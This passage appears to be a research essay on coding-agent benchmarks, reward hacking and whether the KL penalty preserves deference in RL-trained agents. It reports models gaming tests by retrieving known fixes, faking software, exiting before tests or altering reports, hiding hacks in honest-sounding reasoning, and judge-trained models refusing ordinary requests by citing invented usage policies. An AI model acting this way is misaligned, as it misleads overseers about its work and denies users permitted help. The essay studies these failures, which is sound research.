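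Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task the same eight-hour limit. The team had first run the tasks with far more time and computing power than they needed, then chose limits that would not affect the results. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. Speed therefore matters less, but models that can keep working for hours have more opportunity to use that ability, which developers may try to build through longer training episodes.

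The team also removed two tasks because models refused them. Each task in version 3.0 was worth about 1.35 points, so a model that refused both lost up to 2.7 points, which gave its developer an incentive to make it refuse less. Removing the two tasks eliminated that incentive, but a refusal on any other task still lowers a model's score, and refusals account for many of the errors that remain in version 4.0. The team removed six other tasks because two had become too easy, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

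The first number in the version now changes when the tasks or their limits change, which means agents have to run the tasks again. The second number changes when the team changes only how it checks the results, so it can regrade the saved work. By that rule, the step from 4.0 to 4.1 changed the verifiers but not the agents' working conditions.

### Which scores developers feature now

Developers can also affect how their models compare by choosing which scores to show. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it featured the model's 80.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro. It also published and explained scores that its safeguards had lowered slightly, which The Decoder notes were marked with asterisks in the comparison chart.

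The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists coding scores of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, but omits SWE-bench and the general version of Terminal-Bench. It does include Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark for scientific research, on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer restrictions that Anthropic offers to approved specialists, scored 75.3%, so the safeguards seem to have lowered the score by less than a point.

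Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode, 4.4 on FrontierSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was further behind on all three. If Fable 5.2 had stopped to ask on 5% of the tasks and scored zero on them, it would have lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points and still beaten both. With leads this wide, a developer can keep a constraint that lowers scores slightly and still come first. But companies tend to feature tests they do well on, although Anthropic's table includes one clear loss to Gemini 4 Carbon, on a test of business workflows. The gaps may also close as the benchmarks age.

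OpenAI still used Terminal-Bench in September. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows version 4.0 among the five charts near the top, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the model scored 57.9%. InfoQ also lists 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark that shares its name with Together AI's agent. The announcement also reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. By November, the main headings of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* were about kinds of work, such as professional documents, computer use and cleaner code.

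OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro about five months after making it. A developer who dropped a useful training constraint to gain a few points on a benchmark might benefit for no longer than that, while the model could stay in use for longer. However, the developer would probably have the same incentive with the next benchmark, as long as unfinished tasks still score zero.

### Scores that come from known answers

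SWE-bench tasks are bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happens. Jain works for Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model, Composer, that competes with the other models in the study.

An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts, usually online and less often from the project's saved history. Fixes were available in the history partly because Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a correction by SWE-bench.

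Cursor then removed the saved history, blocked general internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

Opus 4.8 apparently didn't need most of the answers it found. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, those successes made up about 55 points of its score. The score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed the leaks, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. The 14-point drop is only a rough measure of hacking, because blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, and can't remove fixes that a model memorized in training.

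Cursor repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. The selected results below are percentages, with effort settings in brackets.

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.13 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.33 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.55 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.80 |
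| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.40 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.27 |

Opus 4.8 scored almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open environment, but only six points higher in the sealed one, where models had no access to known answers. About 60% of the apparent progress between the two models therefore disappeared. Among these six models, Composer dropped from third to last and Opus 4.6 rose from last to third. A buyer who trusted the open results would have ranked Composer slightly above GPT-5.4, although it scored 3.6 points lower in the sealed environment.

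Cursor has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public benchmarks because it promotes its own private one. But the score of its own model, Composer, fell the most of any in the study on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor doesn't treat Composer's standard score there as reliable. This makes the audit more credible than if only competitors had done badly.

The differences between developers are harder to interpret. The GPT models lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, but Opus 4.6 lost even less, so the losses don't divide neatly by company. Prompts and effort settings matter too. Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at maximum effort, and Cursor saw more attempts at hacking when it told the model to keep working without stopping. A developer might use that kind of instruction to avoid losing points when the model stops to ask questions, which could increase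 hacking on a benchmark without changing the model's training.

Other tests of SWE-bench Pro found losses of a similar size. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model solved 351 tasks by copying the human solution from GitHub. When they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of them, a loss of 114 tasks, or about 16 points. They also describe *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate project by Zheng and colleagues to repair the benchmark, which hid test files and blocked websites that host code. One model then failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed only 15 it had previously failed.

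Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more often than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released after the models in Cursor's study, is a partial exception to this trend. With internet access, it contacted code-hosting sites in about 5% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro V2 (32 of 642), whereas Opus 4.8 found the fix online in 57% of its attempts in Cursor's audit. The two teams set up their tests differently, though, and the repaired instructions may have given Opus 5 less reason to search.

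None of these audits shows that a developer dropped a training constraint. The researchers took finished models and changed their environment. Nobody compared versions of the same model trained with and without a KL penalty or a horizon limit, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could differ in many ways besides these constraints. A KL penalty also might not have prevented the behavior. If the reference policy already tended to search the web when it got stuck, a model could keep doing so without drifting from that policy.

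### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

An agent can also pass by writing a bad fix that the tests fail to catch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write changes that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan gave the model the issue, the tests a fix has to pass and the beginning of the human solution. It succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

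The paper's first version, from June 2026, reported a figure of 28.6%. Rajan later ran each successful change alongside the human solution and found that on three of the 14 tasks the attacker had only reproduced the correct fix. The result also depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the tests on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs, and on 32.0% when it couldn't see any of the human solution.

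Rajan counted any difference in behavior from the human solution, though some may be harmless. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers Sonnet 4's rate to 8.2% and Sonnet 5.5's to 21.8%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The study still shows that some tests accept wrong answers, but no single percentage describes the whole benchmark.

Models that are simply trying to do well on a benchmark seem to submit wrong fixes much less often. Rajan examined 1,344 passing changes from five of the strongest models on the DeepSWE benchmark and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2, four of 142 passing attempts were confirmed wrong, even though most of the tasks had weak tests. Both counts probably miss some wrong fixes, but they suggest that undetected wrong fixes inflate scores on these benchmarks much less than known answers do on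 SWE-bench Pro, where the difference was in double digits.

Wrong fixes may matter more in training than on leaderboards. The open-weight model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on recorded attempts that its developers selected because they passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these attempts and found that 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the issue described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes, and adding a second reviewer gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No human checked these labels. One of the fixes handled only the exact case in the test. SWE-agent-LM-32B learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning with the same tests would have given the wrong fixes full reward.

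### Rules against hacking

Benchmark makers have introduced rules as well as fixing their benchmarks. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, an attempt that passes by exploiting a loophole, such as finding the solution online, now scores zero. Entrants must submit a step-by-step record of every passing attempt, which an AI judge checks for hacking. Entrants can challenge the judge's findings.

The rules treat cheating separately, defining it as submitters changing the benchmark to their advantage or giving the agent information about particular tasks. The team removes such entries. OpenBlock, which makes the agent OB-1, changed the time limits in one submission and said it hadn't known this was against the rules. The team later found encrypted solutions inside the agent, removed it from the leaderboard and received a public apology. QuantFlow submitted its agent, Pilot, with the test files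 included, which the company called an accident. ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet in several attempts, and the team changed those scores to zero.

These cases are fairly direct evidence that a public ranking can lead some entrants to break the rules, although two of the companies denied doing so on purpose. But the cases concern the software around a model and how people set it up, so they provide little evidence about whether a company that trains its own models would drop a training constraint to rank higher.

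Technical barriers can stop some hacks before a judge has to find them. Terminal-Bench 3.0 and SWE-Bench Pro V2 both move the agent's finished work to a separate container for grading, so the agent can't tamper with the program that marks it. Dan and colleagues found several attempts in which an agent faked a piece of software it couldn't download. The fakes passed in the agent's own container but failed in the clean one. SWE-Bench Pro V2 also blocks all internet access except the agent's connection to the model, whereas Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access and relies on an instruction not to look up solutions.

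Neither approach eliminates weak tests. Rajan found successful attacks on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, even after the 404 hours of repairs. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the attacker succeeded on just two of 62 tasks, and only after it had read the tests. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of the two benchmarks' safeguards, but the Terminal-Bench result shows that tests can be hard to exploit.

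The leaderboard's rules also don't apply to a company that runs a benchmark itself and publishes the result in an announcement. Some developers check their own results anyway. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, notes that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to hacking. Poolside removed the leaked history from the tasks and sent its corrections to the benchmark makers. It also searched its own runs for copied solutions and found no significant hacking. The corrections could only lower its models' scores, so rivals that used the original versions had an advantage.

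Better benchmark rules could make dropping a training constraint more tempting. Composer gained about 21 points on SWE-bench Pro from an open environment, roughly ten times the two points lost to the KL penalty in Norwell and Pinder's example. While so many points were available elsewhere, a developer that wanted a higher score had little need to change its training constraints. Once a benchmark closes its leaks, developers competing for rank have to improve the harness or the training instead. Keeping a constraint that does lower the score would then be a greater disadvantage. However, if developers also use the sealed environment for training, the model has fewer chances to be rewarded for copying.

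## What the KL penalty does and whether it protects anything

A developer that drops the KL penalty to gain a few points gives up whatever the penalty was protecting. In the game described earlier, k was the value of that protection, and it could be negative. The mathematics is fairly clear about what the penalty preserves in an ideal training run, but real runs don't follow it exactly.

### The objective and its best policy

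Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- y is one complete attempt at a task, including everything the agent writes and every command it runs
- π is the policy in training, and π(y) is the probability that it produces the attempt y
- π_ref is the reference policy, and π_ref(y) is the probability that it produces the same attempt
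- r(y) is the reward for the attempt, which is either 1 or 0 under outcome reward
- E[r(y)] is the expected reward, the average over the attempts that π produces
- β (beta) is the weight of the penalty, which is zero or more
- KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the attempts that π produces

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows when π often makes attempts that the reference policy rarely made. An attempt that has become ten times as probable adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the average each time it occurs.

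For any β above zero, exactly one policy is best, as Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible attempts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective as J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) proves that π* maximizes it, because the first term is the same for every policy and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*.

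Ideal training therefore multiplies each behavior's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two behaviors that earn the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

### One task at several penalty strengths

Suppose the reference policy solves a task properly in 20% of attempts, hacks the verifier in 1% and fails in 79%. Proper solutions and hacks both earn a reward of 1. At β = 1, the multiplier is e, about 2.72, for either of these and 1 for a failure, so the weights are 0.544 for proper solutions, 0.027 for hacks and 0.79 for failures. Dividing by their sum, 1.361, gives 40%, 2% and 58%, so the agent passes the verifier 42% of the time. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for a pass is about 22,000, and the agent passes almost every time. In both cases, hacks make up one in 21 passes, the same share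 as before training.

Now suppose the tests are unreliable, so a proper solution passes only half the time, while a hack always passes. The average reward for a proper solution is then 0.5. At β = 0.1, its multiplier is about 148, compared with 22,000 for a hack, and hacks rise from 1% to 88% of attempts. The table gives rounded percentages of all attempts.

| β | Proper (both earn 1) | Hacks (both earn 1) | Failures (both earn 1) | Proper (earns 0.5) | Hacks (earn 1) | Failures |
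|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 1 | 79 | 20 | 1 | 79 |
| 1 | 40 | 2 | 58 | 29 | 2 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 5 | 2 | 52 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | Under 1 | 12 | 88 | Under 1 |

The KL penalty preserves the agent's earlier habits among equally rewarded behaviors, but the agent shifts toward hacking when hacking earns more reward. With the unreliable tests, hacks outnumber proper solutions once the penalty weight β falls below about 0.17. A developer can limit hacking with a larger β, but at β = 1 the agent still fails 69% of the time.

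When hacking and solving the task properly both earn 1 and β is zero, the objective has no single best policy, because an agent that always hacks and one that always solves the task properly both score 1. With β at 0.1, the agent that always hacks scores only 0.54, because raising the hacking rate from 1% to 100% produces a divergence of 4.6. The best policy scores 0.844. As β shrinks, it approaches what Dymetman calls the "filtered model", the reference policy with its failures removed, which still hacks in one success out of 21. The penalty protects the reference policy's hacking along with its proper solutions, because giving up hacking also counts as drift. An agent that never hacked would score 0.839, slightly less than the best policy.

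### Deference under the same formula

Some deferential habits don't reduce reward. For example, an agent might tell the user at the end of a task that it deleted a file. If the verifier never reads that message, attempts earn the same reward with or without it. Any β above zero then preserves the reference policy's habit of telling the user, but at β = 0 nothing in the objective favors keeping it.

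Stopping to ask a question is different, because it earns zero on these benchmarks. Suppose that on one kind of task the reference policy asks 99% of the time, and that finishing without asking passes 80% of the time. The best policy still asks in 98% of attempts at β = 1, but in only 64% at β = 0.2 and 3% at β = 0.1. Several experiments described below used a β of 0.1 or less, so a penalty of ordinary strength probably would not preserve a habit that lowers the score if training reached the optimum.

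The penalty protects occasional habits even less. The model in an earlier example lost four points by asking questions on 5% of tasks, so stopping raises its expected reward by 0.04. At β = 0.1, stopping adds only about 0.005 to the penalty, because the divergence rises sharply when a model adopts behavior the reference policy rarely showed, but very little when it drops something the reference policy did occasionally.

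The penalty also measures changes only in the agent's attempts at the training tasks. If no task includes a user who says "stop", the penalty doesn't measure how the agent's response to that instruction has changed. Similarly, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that reward in standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it, and that any other change is a side effect. Whether an agent trained on bug fixes still stops when a user interrupts it would therefore depend largely on side effects, with or without a penalty.

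### How closely real training follows the formula

In *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, Song and Zhu (2026) compared the formula with the behavior of trained agents. They used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and two small tasks in which the agent picks its next step from a fixed menu. One menu had eight safety tests and the other had 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. The predicted changes in the agent's choices correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for physics.

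Song and Zhu got this agreement only after adjusting β. Training had changed the agents only as much as the formula predicts for a β three to three and a half times larger, because a real run stops after a limited number of updates, short of the optimum. This matters a great deal when β is small. At β = 0.01, the formula predicts that an advantage of one point of reward will multiply a behavior's odds by e^100, a number with 44 digits, and no real run gets near that. Much of the behavior that survives training at such a small β probably survives because the run ended before reaching the optimum.

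Which behaviors training can reinforce also depends on chance. An agent that hacks in 1% of attempts would do so about five times in each 512-attempt round of a run like DeepSWE's. A hack that appears once in a million attempts would have about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 200 rounds. Under the formula, that hack would eventually take over if it earned more reward than honest work, but training can't reinforce a hack the agent never tries.

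The penalty's effect also depends on the reference policy, which some developers periodically replace with the current version of the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy after several such rounds is the one a weaker penalty would produce, in effect the original β divided by the number of rounds. Song and Zhu's training worked this way, so their starting weight of 0.375 amounted to about 0.047 after eight rounds. A developer can therefore truthfully report a constant KL penalty while its model moves further and further from the one it started with.

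### Tests with a learned judge

The early experiments on the KL penalty used a learned model of quality as the reward, not a program that runs tests. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against an imperfect reward model and used a separate "gold" model to stand in for true quality. They found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve true quality.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with newer models. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b supplied the gold scores, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scoring. They then used these smaller judges to train other models to follow general instructions. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising while their gold scores fell. The researchers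 tried to prevent this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but the hacking was similar at every weight and with no penalty.

That sweep didn't include the judges that reason before scoring, which are the paper's main subject. Models trained by those judges also got high scores from the gold judge, but by deception. They refused the user's request, cited an invented usage policy prohibiting it, and praised their own refusal. One was asked for a 350-word essay on habits and replied that the platform did not allow essays. This strategy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark. The runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

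Ackermann and colleagues found a case in which the KL penalty helped a lot. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a language model judge that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the models learned to confuse the judge by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The true accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 37.5%, then fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it.

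The two studies differ in their tasks, judges and models, and neither explains the disagreement. The formula suggests one possible explanation. Strings of brackets are very improbable under the reference policy, so a model that relies on them has to drift far from that policy and incurs a large penalty. A hack that looks more like ordinary writing would incur a smaller penalty.

The same team also replaced the judge with a rule that checks the final answer. The penalty then lowered the accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2%, and barely changed that of the larger one. Their results on GSM8K, in percent of problems solved, were:

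| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The results for the smaller model are averages of three runs, but the larger model's results come without repeat runs. The half-point difference under the rule therefore means little, though the collapse to 1.9% is far too large to dismiss.

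### Gradient regularization as a replacement

The last column of the table shows the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose instead of the KL penalty. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change to the model would lose the reward, and that the reward is more trustworthy on flatter ground. Their method therefore adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. It estimates this penalty by calculating the gradient twice on the same attempts, the second time after changing the parameters slightly. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each model update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which added little to the total time because generating the attempts took 7.4 seconds.

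Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four rows. It also did better when a 3-billion-parameter chatbot was trained from preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano, acting as judge, preferred the chatbot's answers to reference answers 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with no regularization. For a developer worried about hacking, this weakens the case for keeping the KL penalty, at least on tasks like these.

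Whether the method would work for coding agents is less clear. The theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, but a language model produces separate words and commands. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favor regions that are flat but wrong. A hack that passes every time, such as one that ends the program before the tests run, might fall in such a region. The method may discourage hacking, but it doesn't compare the model with the reference policy, so it has no term that would preserve a habit of warning users or asking permission when the reward doesn't depend on it.

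### Tests on programming tasks

The study closest to hacking in coding agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) trained four open-weight models on programming problems with deliberately weak verifiers. The models could pass by creating an object that compares as equal to everything, by exiting before the tests ran, or by altering the test report. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described these hacks and prohibited them.

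The team ran this version with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack at most of these weights. The penalty may have prevented hacking in some runs, but it didn't do so reliably. The formula gives no reason to expect that it would, because the researchers chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, so a hack earned far more reward than an honest attempt.

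The penalty had an unexpected effect on the models' written reasoning. When the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained with no penalty, it wrote openly about the hack. At β = 0.02 it still hacked, but more often wrote as if it were solving the problem. One explanation follows from the formula, though the experiment didn't test it. Because the reward depended on passing the tests and not on what the reasoning said, the penalty could have kept the reasoning close to the reference policy's honest-sounding style while the code changed. If this happens in commercial training, a KL penalty could make hacking harder to catch by reading an agent's reasoning.

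Golechha and colleagues also measured whether hacking made the models misbehave elsewhere. They saw more misbehavior without the penalty, where the models reasoned about the hack, but not in every model. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an overall misalignment rate of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02. On Monitor Disruption, the published measure closest to deference, its rate was 1% without the penalty and 2% with it. These figures come from selected versions of the model, taken just after hacking peaked, and provide no evidence that the penalty made the model defer more to oversight.

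In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a different failure. They rewarded models for confidence in their own answers, without testing the code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write short, confident programs with little reasoning, and within 100 training steps its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens (word fragments) to roughly 1,000 or fewer.

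A KL weight of 0.005 delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. With one measure of confidence, the model trained with the penalty solved 13.0% of the test problems at step 80, while the one trained without it solved 9.3% at step 200. Some of that gap comes from the extra 120 steps. With two other measures, the penalty raised final accuracy by less than one percentage point, and with the fourth, it lowered accuracy from 13.9% to 12.7%. Responses ended at about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens in all four cases.

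For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on test results with no penalty. Its responses were still about 5,300 tokens long after 100 steps, and it solved 15.4% of the problems, so there was no collapse for a penalty to prevent. Test-based training isn't always this stable, though, as the collapses of Lambert's TMax agent show.

### The theoretical dispute

The argument for the penalty is that outcome reward covers very little of what people want from an agent. With β at zero, the objective doesn't include the reference policy, which Dymetman says allows catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities or habits that the new training doesn't use. Zhao and colleagues also give fluency and variety as reasons for the penalty. There is evidence of lost variety in several studies Dymetman cites, where training on right-or-wrong rewards made a model more likely to succeed on a single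 attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, sometimes leaving it below the untrained model.

However, Dymetman doesn't think the penalty reliably prevents this. The formula assumes that training can reach any policy, but a real model can represent only some policies, so training can at best find the best of those. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One available policy is valid 93% of the time and keeps the valid outputs in nearly their original proportions. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. With the paper's numbers, the penalized objective favors the second policy when β is below about 0.064. Lowering β to gain a few points of success can thus destroy the variety the penalty was supposed to preserve, even though the ideal policy would have kept it.

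Kwa and colleagues argued more broadly in 2024 that the penalty can fail completely if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the reference policy produces a nonsensical output once in a billion attempts, and a faulty reward model gives it 10,000 points. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains 100 points of average reward. Its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.15, because the other 99% of its outputs haven't changed, so even at β = 1 the penalty is tiny compared with the gain. If there are always rarer outputs with large enough errors, a policy can raise its reward without limit while barely diverging from the reference policy and without getting any better at the task.

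This argument doesn't apply directly to a verifier that gives either 0 or 1. An agent that hacks in 1% of attempts can raise its average reward by at most 0.01, and to gain more it has to hack more often, which increases the penalty. Outcome reward therefore rules out the most extreme failure, but not the one in the worked example, where an ordinary advantage of half a point was enough for hacks to take over at β = 0.1. The heavy-tailed case is more relevant to developers who add an unbounded learned score to their test results.

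### What a developer gives up at zero

Setting β to zero removes the only term in the objective that favors the reference policy's habits when the verifier doesn't score them. This does not by itself make an agent hack. In the worked example with equal rewards, proper solutions would probably dominate even without a penalty, because training samples and reinforces them 20 times as often as hacks. But the developer can no longer count on the objective to keep the original proportions, and a habit such as warning the user about a deleted file could fade without affecting the score.

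If the model can earn reward by exploiting weaknesses in the verifier, dropping the KL penalty also removes some protection against hacking, though the UK experiments suggest this protection is weak for coding. The loss could be much larger when a learned judge supplies the reward, as it was in the GSM8K experiment. When the tests are reliable, the developer may lose little, and the penalty may even lower accuracy.

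Deference is harder to assess because none of the results above directly measures whether an agent stops when told to or asks before it acts. A direct test would be to train two coding agents that differ only in β, then interrupt them and give them tasks on which a careful agent should ask first. According to the formula, a small penalty should make little difference where asking lowers reward, and more where it doesn't.

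A developer that drops the KL penalty can still monitor drift. Golechha and colleagues recorded the KL divergence during training, which is possible with or without the penalty. A developer could do the same and test deference before and after training. This would require running the reference policy but would not hold down the score. If deference had declined, the developer could add training tasks that reward stopping or asking, which would protect those habits more directly than a general penalty on change.

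In the earlier game, k may be close to zero for a developer with sound tests, in which case a missing KL penalty is weak evidence that the developer sacrificed safety for rank. The value of k is higher for a developer that relies on the reference policy's good behavior and has no other way to preserve it.

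## Which developers dropped the KL penalty, and the reasons they gave

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics. Like DeepSWE's method, GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek's version included a KL penalty, which, according to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), measured drift from a reference policy such as the model after supervised fine-tuning. Many later projects built on GRPO, so a developer that reports using no penalty has usually changed a published method, even if the developer never trained with the penalty.

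### The first removals, in mathematics

In March 2025, three research teams that were studying or trying to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning models dropped the penalty, one of them after testing it. Lambert notes that GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss, whereas older methods subtract it from the reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) tried combinations of the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model and got the best average benchmark scores and the most stable training with neither. The researchers also said that the penalty slowed training, used computing power and gave them another setting to tune.

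*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, gives the fullest argument for removing the penalty. Developers train a reward model on answers from the reference policy, so its scores are reliable only for similar answers, and the penalty keeps the new model from straying beyond them. A program that checks final answers against known solutions doesn't have this weakness, so the team saw no need for the penalty. Dropping it also saved the memory and computation that the reference policy requires, and the team thought it might improve performance, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero.

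This argument works better for mathematics than for software. A program that checks a numerical answer against the correct one is hard to fool, but Rajan found in audits that software tests accept some wrong fixes. A coding agent that drifts far from its reference policy could find more ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

The third team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gave a different reason in *DAPO* (2025). The researchers wrote that a model can move far from where it started as it learns to reason at length, and "thus this restriction is not necessary". But drift can be harmful even if it is common, so this is a good reason only if the starting model has little worth preserving. That was probably true here, because the team started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or ask before acting.

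The DAPO team openly competed on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition. Their first GRPO run scored 30%, while DeepSeek had reached 47% from a base model of the same size. The final method reached 50%, about one problem more than DeepSeek. The results table divides the whole 20-point rise among five changes, which do not include removing the KL penalty. If removal helped, its effect is included in the baseline score or in the gain listed for one of those changes.

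The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a clearer case of a penalty holding back a score. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β at 0.001. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the model back to nearly match the reference policy, and its AIME 2024 score stopped improving. They left the penalty out of their final recipe.

The French company Mistral dropped the KL penalty in June 2025 for its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) acknowledges that the penalty helps keep a model aligned with its starting point, but reports that models trained with GRPO drift substantially anyway and that keeping a copy of the reference policy "incurs a compute cost we find unjustified". Mistral risked more than the DAPO team because Magistral Medium started from Mistral Medium 3, a model already in commercial use. The company reported that the model's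 ability to follow instructions and call functions survived or improved. This is some evidence that useful habits can survive without the penalty, although tests of instruction following don't measure whether a model accepts an interruption.

By then, dropping the penalty was becoming a convention. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, dropped it "following DAPO". The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two more projects that trained without it, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo. It also lists two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, and both reported substantial improvements.

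### The move to coding agents

Together AI dropped the KL penalty from DeepSWE's training in July 2025. It credited DAPO for the idea and explained that without the penalty, training would not keep the model close to its starting point. Lambert's terminal agent, TMax, also ended up being trained without the penalty.

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same explanation as Together AI, that removing the penalty lets the model "optimize more aggressively towards the verifiable reward signal". That signal followed SWE-bench's all-or-nothing scoring rule, so of all the stated reasons, this one ties the removal most closely to how a coding benchmark scores tasks.

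Reinforcement learning raised their 32-billion-parameter agent from 57.8% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 18 tasks out of 500. A 4-billion-parameter version rose from 27.6% to 33.4%. The training included several other changes to GRPO, so these gains don't show how much removing the penalty contributed. The training moved the larger agent from 0.7 points behind an open-source rival, daVinci-Dev, which scored 58.5%, to 2.9 points ahead. Keeping the penalty would have left the agent behind daVinci-Dev only if the penalty alone lowered its score by more than 2.9 points.

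The reference policy in this project probably showed little deference for a KL penalty to preserve. Song and colleagues had trained it to imitate recorded attempts by two other models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, after discarding every attempt that failed the tests. An agent that stopped to ask a question would usually have failed, so few such attempts would have remained in the training data. A KL penalty would mainly have preserved the habit of working through to the end.

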